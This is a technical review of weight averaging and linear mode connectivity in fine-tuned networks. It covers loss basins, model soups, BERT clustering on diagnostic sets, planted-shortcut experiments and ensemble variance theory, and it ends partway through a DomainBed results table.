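Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, are convex in the outputs. The loss of a weighted average of the two models' outputs therefore cannot exceed the same weighted average of their losses, so there can be no loss barrier. This would also hold on an unseen domain if the network is nearly linear in its weights for those inputs. Accuracy has no such guarantee, but it can fall only because of images on which the two models disagree, since if both give the right class the highest score, so does any weighted average of their outputs.

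Work by Fort and co-authors from 2020, cited by Kwok's group, gives near-linearity some support. It found that a linear approximation describes training well after an early chaotic phase. However, a network that stays in the linear range hardly changes its features, and the last-block features of the fine-tuned chest X-ray network had a CKA of only 0.05 with those of the pre-trained model. The fine-tuned X-ray networks were still connected, so near-linearity would be sufficient for connectivity but doesn't seem to be necessary.

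### Wide regions of low loss

Neyshabur's group instead proposed that pre-training leads the network into a wide basin and that fine-tuning stays in it. They define a basin as a convex set S of weight settings with two numbers, ε and δ. Let μ be the mean loss over S.

1. The loss at points in S differs from μ by at most ε on average.
2. From the edge of S, random steps of length about δ raise the loss to at least μ + 2ε on average.
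3. Continuing past the edge along a line through two points of S, by steps of about the same size, does so too.

The first condition requires the loss to be nearly constant inside the basin, and the other two require it to rise outside. For the pair fine-tuned on photos, ε was 0.0038 and δ was 49, with error rate as the loss. The error averaged 21.1 per cent and typically varied by less than 0.4 percentage points. The pairs trained from random weights did not share a basin for any reasonable ε.

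Fine-tuning did not need the final pre-trained weights. The benefit to accuracy levelled off at about the tenth pre-training checkpoint for quick drawings and about the sixtieth for photos and clip art. Neyshabur's group infer that the weights enter their final basin well before pre-training ends. But similar accuracy does not prove that models fine-tuned from these checkpoints are connected.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined such regions more directly in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They added random noise to the 7 or 8 billion weights of each model and retested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. The flat region was wider in larger models. For one model and one safety test, they calculated with 99 per cent confidence that more than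 90 per cent of random directions in weight space leave the score unchanged at a given noise level.

These basins have flat floors partly because the researchers scored the models on benchmarks that count each answer as right or wrong, which hides small changes in a model's confidence. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihoods instead, the landscape was smooth and had no sharp-edged basins.

Chen's group also searched for the most harmful direction and found that every ability disappeared after a very small step along it. Actual fine-tuning directions lay between this worst case and random directions. When the new data resembled what the model had already learned, the landscape along the fine-tuning direction looked much like the landscape along a random one. The flat region was narrower for an instruction dataset that differed more. A model can therefore tolerate a great deal of random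 noise and still have a barrier on the line to another fine-tuned model.

Random changes to the weights can even improve a model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, report that weights that do better on a given task are common near those of large, well-trained models and very rare near those of small ones. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the search with 300 random changes per model at several noise levels, keeping the 20 that score best on school mathematics problems. In 12 of 18 models, at least one of these also improved results on new problems, but on average only a fifth of the selected changes did so. If good solutions lie this close to the starting weights, separate fine-tuning runs probably don't need to move far from them, although neither result shows that the solutions are connected to one another.

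### Confinement by noise

A wide region would not keep runs together if training could wander through it and out the other side. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, argue that the noise in training prevents this. Their toy model is a valley with a level floor whose walls are steeper in some places than in others:

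L(x, y) = ½ g(y) x².

Here y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from its centre line, and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. The loss is zero everywhere on the centre line, so without noise nothing would push a network along it. Noise keeps knocking the network off the line, and where the walls are steep the same sideways displacement costs more. On average, this pushes the network towards the flatter parts of the valley, as if it were moving on the surface

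(T/2) ln g(y),

where T is the strength of the noise. (The paper's formula lacks the ½, which changes the strength of the push but not its direction.) T grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size, the number of examples used in each step.

To test this in real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues built curved low-loss paths between image classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed low along each path, but the curvature, which corresponds to g, rose away from the ends. They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them further, returning them to the path every 15 steps. The networks moved back to the nearer end, even where this slightly increased the loss. They moved faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the argument implies.

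They also repeated the branching experiment of Frankle's group. As the two networks were split later in training, the loss barrier on the straight line between them disappeared quickly, but a bump in curvature remained for longer. Two connected networks can therefore lie on either side of a region that training would rarely enter, and averaging their weights can reach the middle of that region directly.

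All these networks were small image classifiers trained from scratch. The experiments explain why a training run tends to stay in the region it has entered. If fine-tuning behaves the same way, they would also explain why it rarely leaves the region of the pre-trained weights. They do not explain why that region is wide enough to hold several good solutions for a new task.

### Different classifiers and extreme hyperparameters

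Starting from the same pre-trained model does not always keep fine-tuned models compatible. In the DiWA experiments, Ramé and colleagues separately tested two changes, giving each run its own random classifier and drawing the hyperparameters from wider ranges. The table shows accuracy on the unseen art domain of OfficeHome with 20 models.

| Starting classifier | Hyperparameters | Weight average (%) | Prediction ensemble (%) |
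|---|---|---|---|
| shared | mild | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| different | mild | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| shared | extreme | 56.6 | 64.3 |

Using different classifiers made the weight average worse, but it improved the ensemble, which keeps the models separate and can benefit from their extra diversity. The weight average was still more accurate than the usual single model chosen on validation data, which reached 62.9 per cent. In smaller groups of two to nine models, the average could be worse than its members.

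A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that the averaged featurizer outputs the average of the members' features. The averaged classifier then gives

(1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j w_i · φ_j(x),

where w_i is the classifier of model i and φ_j is the featurizer of model j. Only M of the M² terms pair a classifier with the featurizer that trained alongside it. With 20 models that is 5 per cent. The mismatch does little harm if all the classifiers started from the same weights and stayed similar. It matters more if each featurizer has adapted to a different random classifier.

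The mild hyperparameters were learning rates of 1, 3 or 5 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 32, and a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁴. The extreme ranges were 10⁻⁵ to about 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the learning rate, 8 to 45 for the batch size, and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² for weight decay. Both settings used the same three values of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. The highest learning rate was five times the lowest in the mild setting and about 32 times the lowest in the extreme one.

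Part of the fall in accuracy occurs because extreme hyperparameters also make some individual models worse. But the ensemble used equally poor models and lost only 1.8 points, while the weight average lost 10.7, so most of the damage came from averaging incompatible weights. Ramé's group also looked at pairs of models with different learning rates. The larger the gap between the rates, the more the models differed in their errors, but when the gap was too large, the weight average no longer matched the ensemble.

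*How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on satellite images merge better when their training settings are similar. Training each model on a different auxiliary task before fine-tuning makes their starting weights less similar.

### Higher learning rates and longer training

The effect of the learning rate itself is less clear than the effect of differences in it. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* reports that barriers shrink with lower learning rates or larger batches, and Kwok's group found the same for ResNets trained from scratch. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) suggests a mechanism, based on fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Features drifted further at higher learning rates, even for the same total reduction in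 training loss.

But *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* reports that higher learning rates tended to lower the barrier between small language models trained from scratch. In its experiments with satellite images, some models tuned at the lowest rate merged badly. A high rate may steer training towards flatter regions, as the account of Di Carlo's group implies, but it may also move the weights further. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the network and on where training starts, so a low learning rate is not a reliable safeguard.

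Long fine-tuning is a more consistent problem for plain averaging. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned language models of 0.8 to 4 billion weights separately for mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual use and safety. They trained small add-on matrices, called low-rank adapters, and left the original weights fixed, which restricts training more than full fine-tuning does. They saved checkpoints at between a quarter of and five times the training time that gave the best validation loss.

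The average loss barrier between pairs of models grew steadily with training time but stayed below 0.35. Kozodoi and colleagues call this moderate, though a loss increase of 0.35 would multiply a language model's perplexity by about 1.4. They suggest that the adapters keep the models in the pre-trained basin, but they did not run the same test with full fine-tuning, so the adapters' role remains a conjecture.

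Plain averages of the five models did best when each model had trained for a quarter to three quarters of its own optimal time. At five times the optimum, their accuracy was 14 to 23 points lower. Two merging methods that discard small or conflicting weight changes before averaging did not show this decline, and one of them did best with models trained well past their optimum. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) examines the same problem in CLIP and in T5, an older language model, where overtraining harmed those two methods too, according to Kozodoi's group. The group attributes the difference partly to its own larger models and adapters.

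## What connectivity says about how models generalise

Two models can reach the same accuracy on in-distribution (ID) data by relying on different cues. One may recognise a cow by its shape and the other by the grass around it, and only the first will recognise a cow on a beach. If accuracy stayed high along the straight line between two models' weights only when the models relied on the same cues, then testing that line on ID data would show which models will behave alike on an unseen domain. Averaging would also be less useful, since all the models in a successful average would share the same weaknesses.

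### Clusters of BERT models

The main evidence that connected models generalise alike comes from text. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), 100 on QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same) and 48 on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English). All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights. The MNLI and QQP models differed in their random initial classifier and in data order, while the CoLA models differed only in data order.

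For each pair of models, Juneja's group measured the loss on 512 examples at 11 points along the line. Some pairs had large barriers, unlike the image models of Neyshabur's group. To catch bumps that the usual barrier misses, they defined the *convexity gap*, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

CG(θ_a, θ_b) = max barrier(θ, θ′), over all θ and θ′ on the line from θ_a to θ_b.

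In the earlier example with losses of 1.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0, the barrier between the ends is zero, but the convexity gap is 0.2. The researchers then used spectral clustering to look for groups of models with small gaps inside each group and large gaps between groups. They compared two clusters for each task, and the smaller one contained 12 models for MNLI and a single model for CoLA.

They also tested the models on diagnostic sets built to expose shortcuts. HANS, the set for MNLI, contains many pairs like "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer". The first sentence does not imply the second, but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. The set for QQP has questions with reordered words, and the one for CoLA has sentences from linguistics papers not used in the training data.

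| Task | Test data | Score | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | familiar | accuracy (%) | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| MNLI | word-overlap traps | accuracy (%) | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP | familiar | F1 (%) | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| QQP | reordered words | F1 (%) | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | familiar | correlation with true labels | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | sentences from other papers | correlation with true labels | 0.537 | 0.576 |

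The MNLI clusters differ by half a point on familiar data and by 20 points on the traps. The smaller cluster does better on a different kind of trap, where the second sentence is a complete clause of the first. For example, "If it rains, the match is off" does not imply "the match is off". Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the larger cluster use sentence structure, which sometimes misleads them, while those in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words.

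Even the models in the larger cluster misclassified most of the examples where word overlap suggests the wrong label, and their accuracy on these examples had a standard deviation of 11 points. Models in the same cluster can therefore generalise quite differently.

The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. CoLA's smaller cluster contains only one model. QQP's clusters differ more clearly on familiar data (means 7 standard deviations apart) than on reordered questions (2.4 apart), so the smaller cluster may simply contain worse models. Juneja's group consider this explanation for MNLI too, but it does not fit the clause traps, on which models with *lower* ID accuracy tended to do better. Distance in weight space also predicted performance on the diagnostic sets well, so the barriers may not add much information.

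More training would probably not have merged the clusters. During fine-tuning on QQP, some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but in both clusters, models near the centre moved even closer to it.

A curved path with nearly constant loss on familiar data connected MNLI models from different clusters, but the loss on the word-overlap traps rose along that path. Along the straight line between the models, the loss peaked on familiar data but not on the traps.

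### Why RoBERTa did not split

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained for longer, with a slightly different objective and different hyperparameters. Juneja and colleagues found that RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI were much more accurate on the word-overlap traps and formed no clear clusters. They suggest that longer pre-training is the reason.

*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes a mechanism in which enough pre-training may make one set of features stand out as the most useful for the new task, so that every fine-tuning run adopts it. The post cites an experiment in which later RoBERTa checkpoints were more likely to give connected models, but notes that the experiment used only one pair of models per setting.

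This account has two problems. The post treats RoBERTa's fine-tuned models as connected, but although they did not divide into groups as the BERT models did, the barriers between them were about as large. The BERT experiments of Kwok and colleagues also showed that longer pre-training does not reliably keep runs from diverging.

The initial classifier may also matter. When Juneja et al. used linear probing before fine-tuning BERT, so that every run should have started with nearly the same classifier, the convexity gaps shrank and the strong clustering disappeared. This fits the DiWA experiments, where a shared classifier made averaging work better. Differences in the initial classifier cannot be the whole explanation, because the CoLA runs all started with the same one and one run still ended up outside the main cluster.

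### Networks with planted cues

It is hard to establish which cues a model uses in natural data, so Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues added their own in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022). They placed a 3×3-pixel box in CIFAR-10 images at a position that depended on the class. The box is easier for networks to learn than the shape of a cat, so networks trained on these images came to rely on it.

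To find out what a network relied on, the researchers removed the box, moved it to a random position, or kept it and replaced the image behind it with one from another class. Moving the box does not affect a network that recognises the object, but it misleads one that reads the box. Replacing the image has the opposite effect. In general, let I(θ) be the set of such changes that do not raise the loss of a network with weights θ. Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if

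I(θ_a) = I(θ_b).

The definition concerns behaviour under chosen changes to the data, so two networks can satisfy it and still compute their answers differently inside.

Lubana's group then tried to connect networks trained with the box to networks trained without it. The straight line between them crossed a loss barrier, even after the group reordered the neurons. They found simple curved paths with low loss, but reliance on the box changed along these paths, so the loss varied along them when the box was moved or removed.

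Next they took networks trained on boxed images and fine-tuned them on clean ones. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually remained connected to the original and still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two and the network learned to ignore the box. If every original training image had contained an informative box, a barrier appeared even at small learning rates, because the network had learned nothing else it could use on clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore preserve a shortcut from pre-training, and all models fine-tuned from the same network may share it.

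Based on these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks that cannot be linearly connected, even after accounting for symmetries, must be mechanistically dissimilar. They used this idea to design connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which deliberately creates a barrier between the new network and the old one. It needs a small set of clean images as well as images with the cue, and minimises

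L = L_clean + L_barrier + L_invariance / K,

where K is the number of classes. L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean images. L_barrier is the average of |1 − L_cue(θ_t)|, where θ_t is a random point on the line between the current and original weights and L_cue is the loss on images with the cue. Minimising it pushes the loss on that line up towards 1. L_invariance pulls together the average features of each class with and without the cue. The barrier drives the network away from its old mechanism, and the invariance term steers it towards one that ignores the cue. Lubana's group found that both were necessary.

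The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on data in which 80 per cent of the images had a cue, then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images. For CIFAR-100, the colour and position of the box together identify one of 100 classes. In the last column, a high score means the network classifies images by the box instead of the object.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | No box (%) | Correct box (%) | Random box (%) | Replaced image (%) |
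|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CBFT | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary, medium learning rate | 33.6 | 99.0 | 11.4 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CBFT | 34.6 | 69.3 | 23.0 | 27.9 |

CBFT almost eliminated the reliance on the box for CIFAR-10 but only reduced it for CIFAR-100, where accuracy still doubled when the correct box was present. The method also requires knowing the shortcut in advance and collecting images without it.

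### From connection to shared mechanism

These results suggest an argument that averaging can never remove a shortcut:

1. Averaging works only if the models are linearly connected.
2. Linearly connected models rely on the same cues.
3. An average of models that rely on the same cues relies on those cues too.

If all three premises were true, either every model in a working average would use a given shortcut or none would, and averaging would change nothing. The second premise is the weak one. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that models without a linear connection use different mechanisms, which is equivalent to saying that models with the same mechanism can be connected. The converse, that connected models share a mechanism, does not follow. They acknowledge this, although their summary of results treats connected models with different mechanisms as rare and mostly theoretical. The forum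 post goes further and reports the converse as their finding.

A model with two weights shows how the second premise can fail. Let

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is the evidence from an animal's shape and x₂ the evidence from the background. Suppose that in training both always equal the correct label y, which is 1 or −1. The weights (1, 0) use only shape and (0, 1) only background. Every point between them has weights that add up to 1, so it outputs y exactly and has zero loss. The two models are perfectly connected but rely on different cues.

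In a domain where the background always misleads, x₂ = −y, so the shape model is right, the background model is wrong, and their average outputs zero. An average of two shape models and one background model has weights (2/3, 1/3) and outputs y/3, which has the correct sign. With two background models and one shape model, the sign is wrong. Averaging can therefore overcome a shortcut that only a minority of the models use, but not one that all of them use.

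Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, found much the same in BERT. They fine-tuned models to classify film reviews as positive or negative and planted a shortcut in part of each training set. In one, for example, the order of two special tokens revealed the label. Models on the line between two models with different shortcuts stayed accurate on ordinary reviews, but neither shortcut worked around the middle. An average of six models, each with a different shortcut, scored close to chance on the shortcut tests and did better on ordinary reviews than the individual models. When two models shared a shortcut, their average kept it with only a small loss of accuracy.

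These results contradict the second premise and support the third, with one reservation. The models had trained on differently altered data, with the planted shortcut in about a sixth of each training set. Accuracy on those examples fell along the line between the models, so they were connected on ordinary reviews but not on all their training data. Lubana's conjecture concerns networks that minimise the loss on a common dataset. Model soups also use runs on the same data, and most of those runs are likely to learn a shortcut that works on it. Averaging them should therefore remove fewer shortcuts than it did in Zaman's experiments.

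Zaman's group also tested two models whose rules overlapped. One used a special token to determine the label wherever the token appeared, while the other had learned to use it only when a second token was also present. Both models scored perfectly on the test for the narrower rule, because the broader rule also solves it, but models interpolated between them scored lower. Identical answers on a test therefore do not guarantee that two models use the same rule or that averaging their weights will preserve accuracy.

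### Same cue, different mistakes

Models that share a mechanism can still make different errors. For example, two networks may both recognise cows by shape, but one may miss distant cows while the other misses cows behind a fence. Averaging their weights can reduce these errors, even when it cannot change the cue the models rely on.

There is good evidence that connected models make mistakes on different examples. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained groups of five ResNet-20s that shared the early part of their training and split late enough to stay connected. They compared these networks' prediction ensembles with ensembles of five networks trained independently from random weights.

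| Dataset | Single independent network (%) | Connected ensemble (%) | Independent ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4 | 59.8 | 62.9 |

On the two harder datasets, an ensemble of connected networks achieved a little over half the improvement of an ensemble of independent ones, so the connected networks cannot all have made the same predictions. Lion's group then trained connected networks to imitate the independent ones, which closed much of the remaining gap. A connected region therefore contains more varied models than ordinary training finds there.

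Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, describes larger groups of networks that split from a common run. Random weighted averages of the networks in a group had lower training loss than the networks themselves, so loss was low throughout the region between them, not just along the lines connecting pairs. But when the networks had not fitted the training data perfectly, the set of examples that every member of a group classified correctly was much smaller than a single member's accuracy would suggest.

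That count exaggerates the disagreement, because it falls with each added network. Ten networks with 90 per cent accuracy and unrelated errors would all be right on only 35 per cent of examples. The count also does not show whether the networks use different cues or make different mistakes with the same cue. Distinguishing these cases requires changing the cue, as Lubana's group did.

### Newer language models

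Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, tested connectivity across languages in three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. For each task, they trained low-rank adapters in English and in another language, then tested points on the line between the two adapters in the other language. For sentence inference and question answering, performance was mostly flat along the line, and the English adapter already worked well in the other language. For school mathematics, none of the pairs counted as connected.

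Lee and colleagues call two adapters connected only if the English one also performs as well as the other, so the link between connection and generalisation is partly a matter of definition. They kept only the four mathematics pairs in which training in the target language had improved on the original model. In two of these, accuracy rose steadily from the English adapter to the target-language one, so the pair would be connected under an ordinary barrier test. The other two, Llama in Bengali and Qwen in Thai, had a barrier even though both adapters performed about equally well, which shows that models can match in accuracy on a new language without being connected.

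When Lee's group trained only the first third of the English adapter's layers on 500 examples in the target language, most disconnected pairs became connected. Training only the middle third also worked, but training only the final third had little effect. A barrier between two language models can therefore come from a difference in a limited part of the network.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) helps to explain why runs from one pre-trained model often generalise alike, although Yang and Park did not measure connectivity. They pre-trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while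 the OOD test examples mixed the two groups.

The models ended pre-training with nearly the same loss, but their best OOD accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of them again, each with 14 different data orders. Models that had clearly generalised well or badly did so again, and only borderline ones varied much between runs. BERT on MNLI may be a borderline case, with pre-trained features that support more than one strategy.

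Yang and Park trained two models that generalised badly to bring their internal features closer to those of one of the best models, first during further pre-training and then during fine-tuning. Their OOD accuracy rose to 27 and 28 per cent. Training them to imitate the better model's outputs during further pre-training did not have this effect. If larger models behave the same way, averaging more runs from a poor pre-trained model will help less than starting from a better one.

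## Ensembles, variance and diversity between models

Connected models can still make errors on different examples, and a prediction ensemble cancels some of these errors by averaging the models' outputs. A weight average can do the same only if its outputs stay close to the ensemble's. In the DiWA paper, Ramé and colleagues prove that its outputs do stay close when the models are close together in weight space, and then work out how much averaging should lower the expected error on an unseen domain.

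### From averaged weights to averaged outputs

Let θ̄ be the mean of the weights θ_1, …, θ_M, and let Δ_m = θ_m − θ̄ be the displacement of model m from that mean. A Taylor expansion estimates each model's output from the behaviour of the network at θ̄:

f(x, θ_m) = f(x, θ̄) + ∇f(x, θ̄) · Δ_m + ½ Δ_mᵀ H(x) Δ_m + …

Here H(x) contains the second derivatives, which give the rate at which the slopes in ∇f themselves change. Taking the mean over all M models turns the left side into the output of the ensemble. On the right side the displacements add up to zero, so the term with ∇f disappears:

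f_ens(x) − f_avg(x) ≈ (1/2M) Σ Δ_mᵀ H(x) Δ_m.

If Δ is the distance from the mean to the furthest model, this difference and the difference in loss are both of order Δ².

In the toy network f(x) = a·b·x, the difference between the ensemble and the weight average grows with the square of the models' displacement from their average. The models (a, b) = (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) both compute 0.99x, and so does their ensemble. Their weight average, (1, 1), computes x, a difference of 0.01x. Doubling the displacements gives (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2), which have the same weight average. Their ensemble computes 0.96x, so the difference is 0.04x, four times as large.

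The proof gives no figure for a real network because nobody knows H for every input. H may also be larger for images from an unseen domain than for familiar ones. Ramé's group therefore apply the condition loosely, requiring only that the models be linearly connected, and then check by experiment that the weight average performs like the ensemble.

### Flatness and confidence

Wortsman and colleagues compare the two methods by their loss. They take two models, with weight 1 − α on one and α on the other, and derive the approximation

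L_soup − L_ens ≈ ½ α(1 − α) [ −L_soup″(α) + β² E_x Var_Y(δ_Y(x)) ].

L_soup″ is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the models. δ_Y(x) is the difference between the two models' scores for class Y, and the variance is over classes drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities. The factor β rescales the scores so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy.

The curvature term favours the soup when the loss between the models curves upwards like a bowl. The variance term is never negative, so it always favours the ensemble. It is small if the two models give similar scores or if the soup is confident.

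With two classes, the variance is p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability the soup assigns to one class and d is how much the gap between the two classes' scores differs between the models. For d = 2, α = ½ and β = 1, the term adds 0.125 to the soup's loss when p is 0.5, but only 0.005 when p is 0.99.

If the scores changed exactly linearly along the line between the models' weights, the curvature and variance terms would be equal and would cancel. For the soup to beat the ensemble, the loss must therefore curve more than the models' disagreement accounts for, so a bowl-shaped loss is not enough on its own.

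Wortsman's group tested the approximation on pairs of CLIP models with different learning rates, augmentations and seeds. When they left out the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, the approximation correlated strongly with the true difference in both loss and error, and usually had the right sign. At that rate, fine-tuning moves the weights too far for the expansion to apply.

Ensembles usually improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but soups lack this benefit. When Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 models that differed only in their random seed, the soup brought no comparable improvement.

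### The expected error of an average

Ramé and colleagues treat each training run as a random draw of training data, hyperparameters and seed. For an input x with correct answer y, let f̄ be the mean prediction over all possible runs. Three quantities then describe the predictions f and f′ of two separate runs:

- bias² = (y − f̄)²
- variance = E[(f − f̄)²]
- covariance = E[(f − f̄)(f′ − f̄)]

An average of M predictions has the same mean as a single prediction, so the bias does not change. Its variance is 1/M² times a sum of M² products. M of these products pair a run with itself and contribute the variance, while the other M(M − 1) pair different runs and contribute the covariance. With squared error as the loss, this gives

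expected error = bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance + O(Δ̄²).

The last term, the locality term, represents the error added by averaging weights instead of outputs. Δ̄² is the expected squared distance from the averaged weights to the furthest model.

Suppose bias² is 0.10, the variance is 0.08 and the covariance is 0.03, and the models are close enough for the locality term to be negligible.

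| Models averaged | Bias² | Variance/M | Covariance part | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.0285 | 0.1325 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.0013 | 0.0295 | 0.1308 |
| no limit | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The improvement over a single model is ((M − 1)/M) · (variance − covariance), so five models give 80 per cent of the maximum gain and twenty give 95 per cent. After that, making the models less alike reduces error far more than adding models. Halving the covariance would lower the error of the 20-model average from 0.1325 to about 0.118, whereas adding any number of similar models could not lower it below 0.13.

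Covariance can't exceed variance, so an ensemble never has a higher expected squared error than a single run drawn at random. A weight average can have a higher error than that run if the locality term is large enough. Even when the guarantee holds, it is relative to a typical run, not the best one.

### Measures of diversity

The covariance in this formula is an expectation over all possible runs, so experimenters usually count errors instead. For two classifiers, let N₁₁ be the number of test examples that both get right, N₀₀ the number that both get wrong, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ the numbers that only one gets right. Two common measures are

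ratio-error = (N₁₀ + N₀₁) / N₀₀

and

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁).

Q is known as the q-statistic. More diverse models have a higher ratio-error but a lower Q.

If two models each misclassify 20 of 100 images and their errors are unrelated, they should share about 4 errors, which gives a ratio-error of 32/4 = 8 and a Q of 0. If they share 10 errors, the ratio-error is 2 and Q is 0.75. If they share all 20, the ratio-error is 0 and Q is 1.

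Ratio-error also depends on accuracy, which makes it harder to compare across models of different accuracy. For two models with independent errors, it is 8 at 80 per cent accuracy but only 3 at 60 per cent, while Q is 0 in both cases. In the clip-art experiment by Neyshabur's group, the ratio-error was 0.38 for the two fine-tuned networks and 0.30 for the two trained from random weights. The second pair's lower accuracy may explain some of that gap.

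Ramé and colleagues also compare the models' internal features, which neither of these measures uses. They take one minus the CKA similarity of the models' final features, and this led them to the same conclusions as ratio-error.

### Tests on OfficeHome

To test the theory, Ramé's group fine-tuned ResNet-50s on the clip art, product pictures and photos in OfficeHome and tested them on its art images. They formed sets of two to nine models, some from separate runs and some from checkpoints saved every 50 batches during one run. Then they compared each set's weight average with its prediction ensemble.

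The weight average and the ensemble had similar accuracy, but the weight average was slightly and consistently better. The same happened on the art domain of PACS. The bound of order Δ² limits the size of the difference but not its sign, so it cannot explain why the weight average did better.

The gain over the members' mean accuracy grew with their ratio-error. It grew faster in larger groups, as the formula implies, because the factor (M − 1)/M rises from 0.5 for two models to 0.89 for nine.

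Models from separate runs were more diverse than checkpoints from one run. To test whether this diversity affected accuracy, the researchers took 60 models from 60 runs and 60 checkpoints from one good run. They ranked each set by validation accuracy and averaged the best M of each. The two averages were about equally accurate for small M, but as M grew, the average from separate runs became the more accurate one.

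Changing the training objective made the models even more diverse. Ramé and colleagues trained some models with plain fine-tuning, some with interdomain Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, and some with CORAL, which penalises differences in feature statistics between domains. A soup of 20 plainly fine-tuned models reached 67.3 per cent on art, and a soup of 20 models from all three methods reached 68.4 per cent. With 60 models, the scores were 67.7 and 69.1. CORAL also gave better single models than plain fine-tuning, so diversity may not explain the whole gain. But soups of CORAL models alone scored lower than the mixed soups, at 67.7 per cent with 20 models and 68.2 with 60.

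### Diversity against closeness

Low covariance requires models whose outputs differ, while a small locality term requires weights that are close together. Training choices that help with one often hurt the other. On OfficeHome, giving the models different random classifiers hurt the soups but helped the ensembles. With 60 models, the ensemble with different classifiers reached 68.5 per cent on art, against 67.7 for the best plain soup. A weight average therefore cannot use some of the diversity that helps an ensemble. As a compromise, Ramé's group suggest building several weight averages from different starts and ensembling them.

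Fine-tuning can also move two models in different directions from their shared pre-trained weights. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between these directions for pairs of CLIP models. The larger the angle, the more averaging their weights tended to improve on the pair's mean accuracy. Varying the seed, learning rate or augmentation widened the angle. In most of their experiments that varied a single setting, averaging the models trained with the two extreme values beat the best individual model in the range.

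Training models to differ from one another has worked less well. In *Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Few-Shot Domain Adaptation*, Xu (2023) trained models in pairs and penalised each pair for having similar gradients. Soups of these models scored 88.5 per cent on PACS and 77.9 on VLCS, compared with 89.0 and 78.6 for DiWA. Xu averaged fewer models (40 for PACS and 30 for VLCS, compared with 60 for DiWA), but found negligible gains beyond 20 on both datasets, so the smaller numbers probably explain little of the shortfall.

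In *DART*, Jain, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) first train one network, then copy it and train each copy with a different kind of image augmentation or on a different domain. After a set number of epochs, they average the copies' weights, restart every copy from the average and repeat. The copies diverge between averaging steps but stay close enough to remain in the same basin. In their toy model, the time the averaged network takes to learn a noisy feature grows in proportion to the number of copies, because each copy picks up different noise and averaging dilutes it.

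### Scores on DomainBed

Ramé and colleagues then ran the full DomainBed comparison, starting each ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights with a linear probe as the classifier. All methods in the table used the same 20 runs per data split. For the single model and the moving average, they chose the run with the best ID validation accuracy. The last column also includes TerraIncognita.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | Mean of all five (%) |
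|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
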